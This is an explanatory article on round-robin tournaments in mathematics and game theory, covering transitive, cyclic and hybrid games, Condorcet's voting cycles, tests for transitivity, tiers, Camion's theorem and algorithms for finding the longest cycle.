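# Transitive, cyclic and hybrid tournaments, and when a single ranking can summarise them

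## What is a round-robin game, and what would it mean to rank its players?

A round robin is a competition in which every player meets every other player. Chess clubs and football conferences hold them, and the same structure appears wherever people compare things two at a time, as when voters choose between candidates, biologists record which animal in a group gives way to which, or programmers set game-playing programs against one another. Mathematicians call the pattern of who beats whom a tournament. According to a column of the American Mathematical Society (AMS), the statistician H. G. Landau, who developed part of the theory, took up tournaments because he was studying pecking orders, in which one chicken of each pair dominates the other.

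A natural way to summarise the results is to list the players from best to worst. Sometimes one list fits every result, but if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors, every list contradicts at least one result. Game theorists classify round-robin games by how far such loops extend: a transitive game has no loops, a cyclic game has a loop that includes every player, and a hybrid game has loops, but none that includes every player.

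### From win probabilities to arrows

The word "player" covers anything that people compare in pairs: a person, a team, a strategy, a program, a candidate. The raw material is a table of win probabilities. Each entry is the probability that the player in the row wins a match against the player in the column. Here is one for three players, with invented numbers:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
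| **2** | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| **3** | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

It is convenient to move the zero point so that an even contest scores 0. Write p_ij for the probability that i wins a match against j, and set P_ij = 2p_ij − 1. This is the conversion that Vadori and Savani (2023), in *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating*, use, and the new table P is the payoff matrix:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
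| **1** | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| **2** | −0.40 | 0 | −0.30 |
| **3** | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |

The entry P_ij is player i's average score against player j when a win counts +1 and a loss −1, so it always lies between −1 and 1. If player 1 wins 70 of 100 matches against player 2 and loses 30, the surplus is 40 wins, or 0.40 per match, so P_12 = 0.40. Since one player's win is the other's loss, p_ji = 1 − p_ij, and so P_ij = −P_ji. Half the table is therefore enough to reconstruct the rest.

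This also explains why people speak of a "game" here even when the players are candidates or chickens. Imagine two people who each pick one player from the list to compete for them. Whoever picks i collects P_ij from whoever picks j. Vadori and Savani treat P in just this way, as a game between two choosers in which one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. (Notation varies. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, give the letter P to the probability table itself, so an even contest appears there as 0.5.)

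Player i beats player j when P_ij is above zero, meaning that i wins more often than not. If P_ij = 0, the two players tie. A game is regular when no two different players tie. In the small example, players 1 and 3 both beat player 2 but tie with each other, so the game is not regular. Changing the 0.50 between players 1 and 3 to 0.51 would make it regular.

Two players tie when neither has an advantage over the other across many encounters. A draw is the outcome of a single encounter, so two players can tie without ever drawing. Exact ties complicate the theory, and Vadori and Savani sometimes assume a regular game to simplify their statements.

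A regular game can be drawn as a diagram called a tournament, with a dot for each player and one arrow between every pair of dots, pointing from winner to loser. With n players it has n(n−1)/2 arrows, so six players need 15. The diagram omits win rates by design, so a player who wins 51% of the time gets the same arrow as one who wins 99% of the time. The AMS column similarly notes that for sports scores, the arrow shows who won but not by how much.

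The arrows can mean two different things. Erdös and Moser, in *A Problem on Tournaments*, define a tournament as the outcome of a round robin without draws, so each arrow records a single match. Strang, Abbott and Thomas (2020), in *The Network HHD*, draw an arrow when one competitor has a better than even chance of winning, or "usually beats" the other. The mathematics is the same either way, but the evidence behind the arrows is very different. If i wins 55% of its matches against j, an arrow based on a single match points the wrong way 45% of the time. If six players meet once each, and the better player in every pair has a 70% chance of winning, independently of the other matches, all 15 arrows will be right in roughly one round robin in 200.

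"Beats" therefore refers to the tendency, not the result of a single game. Nobody can observe the tendency directly, but, as Bertrand and colleagues note, many real games have large databases of past results from which to estimate it.

### Six players, three versions

This example uses a regular game with six players, A to F. In version 1, A beats everyone. B beats C, C beats D, and D beats B. B, C and D each beat both E and F, and E beats F. In the tables below, a 1 means that the row player beats the column player, and the last column shows how many players the row player beats.

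Version 1:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| **B** | 0 | – | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **D** | 0 | 1 | 0 | – | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **E** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 1 | 1 |
| **F** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

Version 2 differs in one result: B beats D.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
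| **A** | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| **B** | 0 | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **D** | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **E** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 1 | 1 |
| **F** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

Version 3 is version 1 again, except that F beats A.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| **B** | 0 | – | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
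| **C** | 0 | 0 | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **D** | 0 | 1 | 0 | – | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **E** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 1 | 1 |
| **F** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 1 |

The win totals add up to 15 each time, as they must, because every arrow gives exactly one player a win. (This is a handy check on any league table without draws. The AMS column asks whether six players could finish with totals of 4, 4, 4, 3, 3 and 2; they could not, because those add up to 20.)

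The same column describes a favourite trick of sportswriters, who follow a chain of wins from a weak team up to the strongest team in the league. A single arrow can determine whether such a chain exists. In version 1, F beats no one, so no chain can start from F. In version 3, F beats A, and A beats everybody else, so F has a chain of wins to all five other players even though it looks the weakest.

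### Rankings and ratings

A ranking is an order of the players. A rating gives each player a number, and listing the players from highest to lowest rating produces a ranking. You can't recover the ratings from the ranking, because ratings of 100, 99 and 3 produce the same ranking as ratings of 100, 50 and 3.

The win total is about the simplest rating there is. In version 2, all six totals differ, giving the order A, B, C, D, E, F. In version 1, B, C and D are tied with three wins each.

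Two sensible ratings of the same results can produce different rankings. Langville and Meyer's book on rating methods has an example with five American college football teams, which Richard Wilders goes through in his review of *Who's #1* for the MAA, the Mathematical Association of America. Each team played each other team once:

| | Wins | Points scored minus points conceded |
|---|---|---|
| Miami | 4 | 91 |
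| Virginia Tech | 3 | 90 |
| North Carolina | 2 | −40 |
| Virginia | 1 | −17 |
| Duke | 0 | −124 |

North Carolina ranks third by wins and Virginia fourth, but they swap places when ranked by points, even though North Carolina won their game 7–5. Wilders attributes the swap mostly to their games against Duke, the weakest team, which Virginia beat by 31 points and North Carolina by 3. Neither rating is wrong, because whether a heavy win over a weak opponent should count for more than a narrow win over a rival depends on what the ranking is for.

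### What people want from a ranking

Someone who asks for a ranking of the players may want it to do at least three different things: agree with every result, predict how often each player wins, and identify the best player.

A ranking agrees with a set of results if i stands above j whenever i beats j. Strang and colleagues call such results consistent with the ranking. One misplaced pair among 15 is enough to break agreement. College football analysts use a softer standard and count the exceptions. *Minimizing Game Score Violations in College Football Rankings* defines a violation as a past game whose winner is ranked behind its loser. Roughly 100 ranking systems existed for the sport at the time, and every earlier system produced at least 38% more violations than the minimum. Violations are counted from single games, so a ranking that minimises them reflects the season's luck as well as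 the teams' strength. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that most of those systems were built for something other than agreement.

Predicting how often one player will beat another takes more than a ranking. The same ranking fits a game in which the better player of every pair wins 51% of matches and a game in which the better player wins 99%. Prediction also requires a rating for each player and a rule that turns two ratings into a probability. The best-known example is the Elo ratings that chess federations use. Bertrand and colleagues also distinguish their own work on predicting match-ups from work that "only" ranks players.

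How well ratings predict matches also depends on whether they were computed from those same matches. Langville and Meyer computed Elo ratings for the 2009–10 season of the National Football League. Ratings from the full season picked the right winner in 75.3% of that season's games, while ratings computed only from earlier games picked 62.2%. Picking winners is a coarser test than predicting how often each side wins, since a forecaster who gives the favourite a 51% chance makes the same pick as one who gives it 95%.

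The ranking that best matches past results may not best predict future ones, but the trade-off appears small, at least in college football. *Minimum violations and predictive meta-rankings for college football* (2013) presents two models designed for both aims and compares them with 75 other systems on games not used for fitting. One model predicted best of all and came within 0.64% of the best possible match to past results. The other minimised violations, and its prediction total was 2.55% below the best.

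Sometimes we need only a winner, not a full order. *Minimal Stable Sets in Tournaments* (2008) states the problem as one of choosing from a whole set of alternatives while staying faithful to the comparisons between pairs. This is easy if one player beats everyone else, as A does in versions 1 and 2. A is the best player there regardless of the results among the other five. In version 3 no player beats everyone else, and it is much less obvious what "best" should mean.

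### Condorcet's voters

The idea that the best option is the one that beats all the others has a long history in voting theory. In an election the players are the candidates, and p_ij is the share of voters who prefer i to j. The Marquis de Condorcet worked through several such elections in a book published in 1785. *The French Connection* (Barnett, 2020) translates and explains parts of it. In one example, 60 voters choose among candidates X, Y and Z. X is the first choice of 23 voters, Y of 19 and Z of 18, so X wins an election that counts only first choices. But when voters' second choices are also used to compare the candidates in pairs, Z beats X by 37 votes to 23 and Y by 41 to 19. Condorcet held that Z should win, even though Z has the fewest first choices.

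Then he kept the first choices as they were and changed the second choices. Now X beats Y by 33 to 27, Y beats Z by 42 to 18, and Z beats X by 35 to 25. The payoffs are 0.10, 0.40 and about 0.17. This is a cycle, a chain of different players in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. No order of the three candidates matches all three majorities, and no candidate beats both of the others.

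Modern accounts usually reduce the example to three voters, as Strang and colleagues do. One voter prefers X to Y to Z, another prefers Y to Z to X, and the third prefers Z to X to Y. Each majority is two to one, and the cycle is the same. This is the oldest well-known case, and people still find it surprising because each voter's order is consistent and the cycle appears only when somebody adds up the votes.

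Condorcet also counted the possible patterns of results. Three candidates make three pairs, and each pair can go either way, which gives eight patterns. Six of them put the candidates in an order, and the other two are loops. With five candidates there are 1,024 patterns, of which only 120 are orders. Orders quickly become a small minority of the possible patterns as candidates are added, but these counts are not probabilities, since voters' preferences are hardly random.

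Condorcet still favoured pairwise comparison. According to Barnett, Condorcet's rule was to accept the majorities one at a time, starting with the largest, and to stop as soon as they settle the outcome. Historians have struggled to work out what he meant for larger elections, but the rule is clear for three candidates. Here it accepts Y over Z (42 votes), then Z over X (35 votes), and elects Y, although 33 of the 60 voters prefer X to Y.

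## What makes a game transitive, cyclic or hybrid?

Without ties, three candidates like Condorcet's can only form an order or a cycle. With four players there is a third possibility, in which three players form a cycle and the fourth either beats all of them or loses to all of them. Four players have six pairings and therefore 64 possible patterns of arrows. Of these, 24 are orders, 24 contain a cycle through all four players, and 16 are of the third kind.

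### The three definitions

Bertrand and colleagues call a game fully transitive if, for any three players i, j and k, i beats k whenever i beats j and j beats k. They call it fully cyclic if a single cycle contains all the players. Vadori and Savani adopted both definitions, dropped the word "fully", and called a game hybrid if it is neither transitive nor cyclic.

Hybrid is a broad category. A hybrid game with 100 players might have one cycle of three players and otherwise be perfectly ordered, or it might have a cycle of 99 players and one player who loses to everybody.

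The six-player example has one version of each kind. Version 1 is hybrid. B beats C and C beats D, but B doesn't beat D, so the game isn't transitive. It isn't cyclic either, because everyone in a cycle loses to somebody and A never loses. Version 2 is transitive, since each player beats exactly the players who come later in the alphabet. Version 3 is cyclic because A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, D beats E, E beats F, and F beats A.

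Version 1 has 15 results. Reversing any one of the three among B, C and D makes the game transitive, as in version 2. Reversing the result between A and F makes it cyclic, as in version 3. Reversing any one of the other 11 leaves it hybrid.

A single upset can turn a transitive game into a cyclic one, without the game being hybrid in between. If F beat A in version 2, there would be a cycle through all six players, even though the other 14 results would still fit the order from A to F. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) constructs very long cycles this way, by starting from a perfect order and making the top player lose to the bottom one.

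### Four tests for a transitive game

In a regular game, the following four statements are either all true or all false:

1. The game is transitive.
2. The game has no cycle.
3. The game has no circular triad, meaning a cycle of three players.
4. The win totals of the n players are 0, 1, 2, ..., n−1, in some order.

Gutev (2024), in *Extension of Hyperspace Selections*, a topology paper with an appendix on tournaments, lists these equivalences among others. The proofs are short.

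A transitive game has no cycle. Suppose it had one. The first player in the cycle beats the second, who beats the third, so by transitivity the first beats the third. The third beats the fourth, so the first beats the fourth too, and so on up to the last player. But the last player beats the first, which is a contradiction. (This also shows that no game is both transitive and cyclic.)

A circular triad is a cycle, so a game with no cycle has no circular triad. A regular game with no circular triad is transitive. To see why, suppose i beats j and j beats k. Then k can't beat i, because that would create a circular triad, and i and k don't tie, so i beats k.

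In a transitive game with n players, each win total from 0 to n−1 occurs exactly once. If i beats j, then i also beats everyone j beats, so i has at least one more win than j. One player of every pair beats the other, so no two players have the same total. Since only n totals are possible, the n players must take all of them.

Conversely, suppose the win totals are 0 to n−1. The player with n−1 wins never loses and so belongs to no cycle. Everybody else lost to that player, so removing them leaves the other n−1 players with their original totals, 0 to n−2. The same reasoning applies to the player with n−2 wins, and then to each player below, so no player belongs to a cycle.

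Test 4 is the easiest to use because it needs only the league table. Version 2 passes, but versions 1 and 3 fail because each has three players tied on three wins.

Test 3 is more surprising because it relies on every long cycle containing a circular triad. In a cycle of four or more players, if the third player beats the first, then the first three form a circular triad. Otherwise the first beats the third, and dropping the second leaves a shorter cycle. Repeating this eventually produces a triad. In version 3 the cycle is A, B, C, D, E, F. A beats C, D and E, so B, C and D drop out in turn. This leaves a triad in which A beats E, E beats F, and F beats A.

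The win totals determine how many circular triads there are. Gutev credits this result to the statisticians Kendall and Babington Smith. If three players don't form a circular triad, exactly one of them beats the other two. A player with s wins beats both members of s(s−1)/2 pairs, so summing s(s−1)/2 over all players gives the number of triples that are not circular. Six players make 20 triples. In version 1 the sum is 10 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 19, which leaves one circular triad, and in version 3 it is 6 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 15, which leaves five.

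Another test on Gutev's list is to count the line-ups of all the players in which each player beats the next. Every regular game has at least one, and a transitive game has only one. Version 1 has three (ABCDEF, ACDBEF and ADBCEF), because the loop of B, C and D can start at any of its members.

### The kind depends on who is on the list

Removing players from a transitive game always leaves a transitive game, but a cyclic game can become hybrid or transitive, or stay cyclic. Removing F from version 3 leaves a hybrid game, with A on top, the loop of B, C and D in the middle, and E at the bottom. Removing only B leaves a cyclic game, and removing D, E and F leaves a transitive one.

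So whether chess is transitive depends on which players are included, and adding players can change the answer. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, point out that a player who seems to be dominated may belong to a cycle whose other members nobody has observed yet. For example, someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper is better.

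In some games, no selection of players is hybrid. Imagine five players around a table, each of whom beats the next two clockwise. In a regular game, a hybrid selection would have to include a circular triad and a player who beats all three of its members or loses to all three. Here nobody beats or loses to more than two players. Moon (1979), in *Tournaments whose Subtournaments are Irreducible or Transitive*, characterised all the tournaments with this property. ("Irreducible" is a mathematicians' word for cyclic.)

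A hybrid game can have as many circular triads as a cyclic one, or more. The same five players form five circular triads. If we add a sixth player who loses to everyone, the game becomes hybrid but still has five. The cyclic game that results when F beats A in version 2 has only four.

### The same words with other meanings

The definitions so far depend only on who beats whom. Some papers use "transitive" and "cyclic" for much narrower properties that depend on the sizes of the payoffs.

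Balduzzi and colleagues call a game transitive when every player has a rating and the payoff between two players is the difference between their ratings. For example, ratings of 0.5, 0.3 and 0 give payoffs of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. A game is cyclic in their terms when every player's payoffs average zero, so that wins against some opponents balance losses to others. "Additive" is a clearer name for the first kind of game, and "zero-average" for the second.

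Every additive game is transitive in the ordinary sense, because the player with the higher rating always beats the one with the lower, but a transitive game need not be additive. Strang and colleagues give an example of a transitive game that is far from additive, in which A beats B 99% of the time, B beats C 99% of the time, and A beats C only 51% of the time.

The example is not additive in log-odds either. Many rating systems, including Elo, use log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), instead of payoffs. Adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds. A has odds of 99 to 1 against B, and B has the same odds against C, so for the example to be additive, A would need odds of 99 × 99, or 9,801 to 1, against C.

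Strang and colleagues call games that are additive in log-odds "arbitrage free", because nobody can expect to profit by betting on results around a loop. In such a game, wins all the way round any loop are exactly as likely in one direction as in the other. Their example fails this condition, because the probability that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is about 0.48, while that of the three opposite results is about 0.00005.

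The counterpart to the zero-average game is the "favorite free" tournament, in which each player is as likely to beat all opponents as to lose to all of them. Each player's log-odds of winning therefore sum to zero, which isn't quite the same as payoffs summing to zero. For example, a player who wins 90%, 30% and 30% of the time against three opponents has an average payoff of zero, but log-odds that sum to about 0.5.

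"Monotonic" also has two meanings. Balduzzi and colleagues use it for games in which the payoff is an increasing function of the rating difference, with the same function for every pair. In such a game, A would have a larger rating lead over C than over B, so it should do at least as well against C as against B. The 99–99–51 game is therefore not monotonic in this sense. A year later, Czarnecki and colleagues used "monotonic" for any game that is transitive in the ordinary sense, which includes the 99–99–51 game. Vadori and Savani cite both papers as using "monotonic" to mean transitive, but only the later one does.

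| | Transitive game | Cyclic game | Additive game | Zero-average game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and colleagues | fully transitive | fully cyclic | Elo game | – |
| Vadori and Savani | transitive | cyclic | Elo game | – |
| Balduzzi and colleagues | – | – | transitive | cyclic |
| Czarnecki and colleagues | monotonic | – | – | – |
| Strang and colleagues | transitive | cyclic | arbitrage free, or perfectly transitive | favorite free, or perfectly cyclic |

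### Zero-average games are cyclic, but not the reverse

A regular zero-average game with more than one player is always cyclic. To prove this, let x be any player, and let U contain x and every player who has a chain of wins leading to x. Nobody outside U beats anybody in U, because that win would begin a chain leading to x. There are no ties, so everyone in U beats everyone outside it.

Each player's payoffs sum to zero, so the total for all the players in U is also zero. Matches between two members of U cancel out, since P_ij + P_ji = 0, so the members' payoffs against outsiders must sum to zero too. Those payoffs are all positive, so there are no outsiders, and everyone has a chain of wins leading to x.

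Since x could be any player, everyone has a chain of wins to everyone else, so the whole game is a single tier. Paul Camion proved in 1959 that a regular game like this has a cycle through all its players. Strang and colleagues prove a log-odds version of the result, also by summing over a group of players.

The converse is false. Suppose the favourite in every pair of version 3 wins 70% of the time, for a payoff of 0.40. The game is cyclic, but A is the favourite against four opponents and the underdog against one, so A's average payoff is (4 − 1) × 0.40 / 5 = 0.24.

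Different win rates can bring every player's average payoff to zero without changing the favourite in any pairing. Suppose F beats A 85% of the time, while A beats B, C and D 60% of the time and E 55% of the time. B, C and D each beat E and F 55% of the time, and the other favourites still win 70% of the time. A's payoffs against B, C, D, E and F are then 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.10 and −0.70, which sum to zero, and each other player's payoffs also sum to zero.

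Every regular cyclic game has the same arrows as some zero-average game. Whenever i beats j, there is a chain of wins from j back to i, so the win belongs to a cycle. If every player in that cycle receives the same positive payoff against the next, each gains as much as it loses. Adding up these payoffs for every win produces a zero-average game with the original arrows. Similarly, every regular transitive game has the same arrows as some additive game, because each player's number of wins can serve as its rating. The two sets of terms therefore describe the same patterns of arrows but place different requirements on the payoffs.

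### Ties

The proofs above assume no ties, but ties are common in some kinds of data. For example, Czarnecki and colleagues study deterministic strategies, which produce the same result every time they meet, so two strategies that draw once always draw.

A game in which every pair ties is transitive, because the definition rules out only games in which i beats j, j beats k, and i fails to beat k, and here no player beats another. Strang and colleagues also count this game as transitive, because all the players can share one rank. They count it as cyclic too, because they allow a chain of arrows to pass through a tie in either direction. Vadori and Savani define a cycle as a series of actual wins, so the game isn't cyclic under their definition.

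The four tests are also no longer equivalent when ties are allowed. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and A ties with C. This game has no cycle, but it isn't transitive either, so it counts as hybrid. Or suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, while A ties with C and B ties with D. This game is cyclic but has no circular triad.

Zero-average games are no longer necessarily cyclic either. If rock-paper-scissors gains a player who ties with everyone, every average is still zero, but the new player belongs to no cycle, so the game is hybrid. Duplicating a player can also change a game's kind. By Vadori and Savani's definition, rock-paper-scissors is cyclic but becomes hybrid with a second copy of scissors, because the two copies tie with each other and no cycle contains all four players. Balduzzi and colleagues regard the two games as essentially the same.

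Vadori and Savani say that their results need a slightly stronger definition of transitivity when ties are possible. They add the condition that if i beats j and j ties with k, then k doesn't beat i. The ordinary definition already implies this. If k beat i, then transitivity would require k to beat j, because i beats j, but j and k tie.

In a transitive game, two players who tie with the same opponent need not tie with each other. Suppose A beats C, and B ties with both. The game is transitive, but no rating can put A above C and also give equal numbers to every tied pair, since A and C would both have to equal B. For transitive games with ties, Vadori and Savani therefore prove only that some rating puts the winner of each pair above the loser.

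A stricter definition would replace "beats" with "beats or ties with" throughout. The game would then no longer count as transitive, because C ties with B and B ties with A, but C loses to A.

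## How long is the longest cycle, and how is it found?

No cycle in a hybrid game contains every player, so even the longest leaves someone out. Vadori and Savani call a cycle maximal if no other cycle in the game is longer. Mathematicians often use "maximal" in a weaker sense, for something that can't be enlarged by adding to it. In version 3 of the six-player example, no single player can be added to the loop of B, C and D, because A beats all three and E and F lose to all three. But the loop isn't maximal in Vadori and Savani's sense, since version 3 has cycles of six.

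A game can have several maximal cycles. Version 3 has three (ABCDEF, ACDBEF and ADBCEF). If every member of one circular triad beats every member of another, the game has two maximal cycles with no player in common.

In a regular game, the win totals alone determine the length of the longest cycle, and a cycle of that length is quick to construct. Neither is true in a game with ties.

### Tiers and their order

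Two players belong to the same tier if each has a chain of wins to the other. If i shares a tier with j, and j with k, then i and k also share a tier because the chains can be joined, so each player belongs to exactly one tier. A player in no cycle forms a tier alone. No tier has exactly two members, since each would have to beat the other.

In version 1, A is in the first tier, B, C and D share the second, E is in the third, and F is in the fourth. Version 2 has six tiers of one player each, and version 3 has one tier of six players.

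In a regular game, if one member of a tier S beats one member of another tier T, then every member of S beats every member of T. Suppose s beats t, but some member t′ of T beats some member s′ of S. Then there is a chain of wins from t to t′, on to s′, and then to s. Since s also beats t, s and t would be in the same tier, which is impossible because S and T are different tiers.

Tiers can't form a loop either. If S beat T, T beat U and U beat S, all their members could reach one another, so the three would be a single tier. The tiers therefore form a transitive tournament, and there is only one way to list them from top to bottom. *Paths, Trees and Cycles in Tournaments*, a survey by Bang-Jensen and Gutin, includes this among its basic facts. This unique order also makes tiers useful for ranking.

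Vadori and Savani give a larger example of 20 players from AlphaStar, an AI system that plays the video game StarCraft II. The top seven tiers have one player each, the eighth has 12, and the ninth has one player, which loses to all the others.

### Camion's theorem

The players in a cycle all belong to the same tier, because each has a chain of wins to every other. The longest cycle therefore can't have more players than the largest tier. By Camion's theorem, every tier with three or more players in a regular game has a cycle through all its players, so the longest cycle in such a game has exactly as many players as the largest tier.

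*Some Proofs about Tournaments* (2011), a course handout from Gustavus Adolphus College, proves this by lengthening a cycle step by step. The proof starts with any cycle inside the tier. One exists because, if i and j are members and i beats j, some chain of wins leads from j back to i. The players in the cycle are c₁ to cₖ, where each beats the next and cₖ beats c₁. Suppose some members of the tier are still outside the cycle.

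A cycle of k players can be extended if a player x outside it beats one of its members and loses to another. Start from a member who beats x and follow the cycle to the first one who loses to x. The player just before that one beats x, so x fits between the two, making a cycle of k + 1 players.

Otherwise, each outsider either beats the whole cycle or loses to the whole cycle. There must be outsiders of both sorts, because if all of them beat the whole cycle, nobody in the cycle would have a chain of wins to an outsider, and if all of them lost to it, no outsider would have a chain of wins back to the cycle.

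A chain of wins leads from the cycle to an outsider who beats the whole cycle. Let z be the first such outsider on the chain, and let y be the player just before z. Since y beats z, y isn't in the cycle, so y must be an outsider who loses to the whole cycle. Then cₖ beats y, y beats z, and z beats c₁, so inserting y and z between cₖ and c₁ gives a cycle of k + 2 players.

Repeating these steps brings the whole tier into the cycle. *An introduction to graph theory* (2023) instead sketches a proof by contradiction, which starts from a longest cycle and shows that nobody can be outside it. Unlike the handout's proof, this one doesn't give a procedure for finding the cycle.

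### Cycles of every shorter length

In *On Subtournaments of a Tournament*, Moon (1966) proved the stronger result that, in a regular game, each member of a tier with m ≥ 3 players belongs to a cycle of every length from 3 to m. Moon credits Leo Moser with a slightly weaker version, which says only that the tier contains a cycle of each of these lengths.

*Frenetic steering in a nonequilibrium graph* (2022) outlines the proof, which makes only two additions to Camion's argument. The first is that every member x of the tier belongs to a circular triad. Within the tier, x beats some players and loses to others. Each player x beats has a chain of wins back to x, so somewhere in that chain a player who loses to x must beat a player who beats x. Those two players and x form a circular triad.

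The second addition lengthens a cycle by exactly one player while keeping x in it. Inserting a single outsider already does this. When the only option is to insert a pair, y and z, they can replace any one player in the cycle other than x, because y loses to everyone in the cycle and z beats everyone in it.

In version 3, for example, E belongs to the cycles AEF, ABEF, ABCEF and ABCDEF. The theorem does not extend to individual wins. A's win over E belongs to no cycle longer than three, because E beats only F, and F beats only A.

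So a long cycle always comes with many shorter ones. Moon showed that a tier of m players has at least m − k + 1 cycles of each length k, so it has at least (m − 1)(m − 2)/2 cycles in total. A regular game with a tier of 12 has at least 55. The minimum occurs when the players can be put in a line so that each beats the next but loses to everyone further along. The only cycles are then blocks of three or more neighbours in the line.

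That game has just one cycle through all its players, but others have many more. Goldberg and Moon proved that a regular game has at least k such cycles if it remains a single tier whichever k − 1 players leave. The five players around a table, each of whom beats the next two clockwise, remain a single tier if any one of them leaves. They have exactly two such cycles, one that moves one seat at a time and one that moves two.

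Typical numbers are far higher. Suppose coin tosses decide all the results among 20 players. There are 19! ways to arrange the players in a ring, and each arrangement is a cycle with probability 1 in 2²⁰, so the average number of full cycles is about 116 billion. A maximal cycle named in a report is therefore usually one of a great many, all of the same length.

### How long the maximal cycle can be

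In a regular game with at least one cycle, the longest cycle has as many players as the largest tier. If every tier has only one player, the game has no cycles and is transitive.

A regular hybrid game has at least one tier of three or more players and at least one other tier. It therefore needs at least four players, and with n players its maximal cycle has between 3 and n − 1 players. Every length m in that range is possible, because we can start with a cyclic game of m players and add the remaining n − m one at a time, each losing to everybody already there.

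### Finding the tiers from the league table

The method is to find the tiers, pick the largest, and build a cycle through it. Finding the tiers requires only the players' win totals.

When the players are listed from fewest wins to most, the first k play k(k−1)/2 pairings among themselves. Each pairing gives one of them a win, so together they have at least k(k−1)/2 wins. If they have exactly that many, none of them beats anyone outside the group. Since there are no ties, everyone outside beats all of them, so a boundary between tiers comes right after the kth player.

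This finds every boundary. If the tiers below a boundary contain k players in all, each of those players beats at most k − 1 others, while everyone above the boundary beats at least k. The list therefore puts those k players first, and their wins total exactly k(k−1)/2. This also means that two players with the same number of wins always share a tier.

Here are the running totals for two versions of the six-player game:

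| k | k(k−1)/2 | Version 1, in the order F, E, B, C, D, A | Version 3, in the order E, F, B, C, D, A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| 6 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

In version 1, the totals match the second column at k = 1, 2, 5 and 6. From the bottom up, the tiers are {F}, {E}, {B, C, D} and {A}, so the longest cycle has three players. Changing the result between A and F gives version 3, where the totals match only at k = 6. All six players then form one tier, so the longest cycle has six players.

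The *Tournament* entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives the special case of this test that decides whether a game is a single tier. Ghosh and Kuchlous (2024), in *New Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Streaming Tournaments*, use win and loss counts to find all the tiers and their order. They knew of no earlier source stating that these counts determine the tiers.

*An Efficient Semi-Streaming PTAS for Tournament Feedback ArcSet with Few Passes* (2021) gives another method, which starts from a line-up of all the players in which each beats the next. A chain of wins that has left a tier can't return to it, so the members of each tier are next to each other in the line-up. In version 1, the line-up ABCDEF splits into the tiers A, BCD, E and F.

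### Building the cycle

Win totals give the length of the longest cycle, but finding a cycle of that length requires the individual results. In version 1, the largest tier contains only B, C and D, which form a loop, so that loop is the longest cycle.

In version 3, we start again from B, C and D. A beats all three, and E and F lose to all three, so no single player can be inserted. The next step is to look for a player among E and F who beats A, and only F does. D beats F, F beats A and A beats B, which gives the cycle B, C, D, F, A. The remaining player, E, loses to D and beats F, so E goes between them, which gives B, C, D, E, F, A.

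Counting wins for n players means reading all n(n−1)/2 results once, and sorting the totals is quick by comparison. Building the cycle is slower if every extension starts with a new search through the results, because the total work can then grow as the cube of n.

You can avoid this by recording, for each outsider, whether it has so far beaten everyone in the cycle or lost to everyone in it. When a player joins the cycle, you then need to compare only that player with the remaining outsiders. When looking for a pair to insert, you can skip pairs that have already failed. You look up each result only a few times this way, so the work grows as n², and twice as many players take about four times as long.

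No method can do fundamentally better, because it has to read nearly all the results. Suppose the results seen so far all fit a perfect order. If two players are at least two places apart in that order and their result is still unread, the lower one might beat the higher, which would create a cycle. For comparison, trying every ring of 20 players would mean checking about 120 million billion arrangements. (Even the fast method needs a list of the players. It is no help with the set of all possible strategies for Go, where some cycles are far too long for anyone to write down.)

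Ghosh and Kuchlous focus on memory more than time, and consider a computer that reads the results one after another and can't store them all. It can find the tiers in one reading, because it needs to keep only a running count for each player. To build a full cycle, their method needs a number of readings that grows as the logarithm of n.

### What ties break

Consider five players, a to e. Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, while a also beats d, d beats e and e beats a. The other four pairs tie.

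These are two circular triads that share player a. Everyone has a chain of wins to everyone else, through a if necessary, so all five players form one tier. But no win connects b or c directly with d or e, so a cycle that included players from both pairs would have to pass through a twice, which a cycle can't do. The longest cycle therefore has three players. The game is a hybrid with a single tier. It isn't cyclic, because its longest cycle leaves out two players, and it isn't transitive, because a beats b and b beats c but a loses to c.

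Camion's argument fails here at its first step. It starts from the cycle a, b, c, and the outsider d loses to a but ties with b and c. So d can't be inserted into the cycle, yet it neither loses to all three members nor beats them all.

A tier can be arbitrarily larger than its longest cycle. For example, fifty circular triads that share one player make a tier of 101 players in which no cycle has more than three. The largest tier may not contain the longest cycle. If the five-player game stands above a separate tier of four players who form a cycle, the longest cycle is in the smaller tier.

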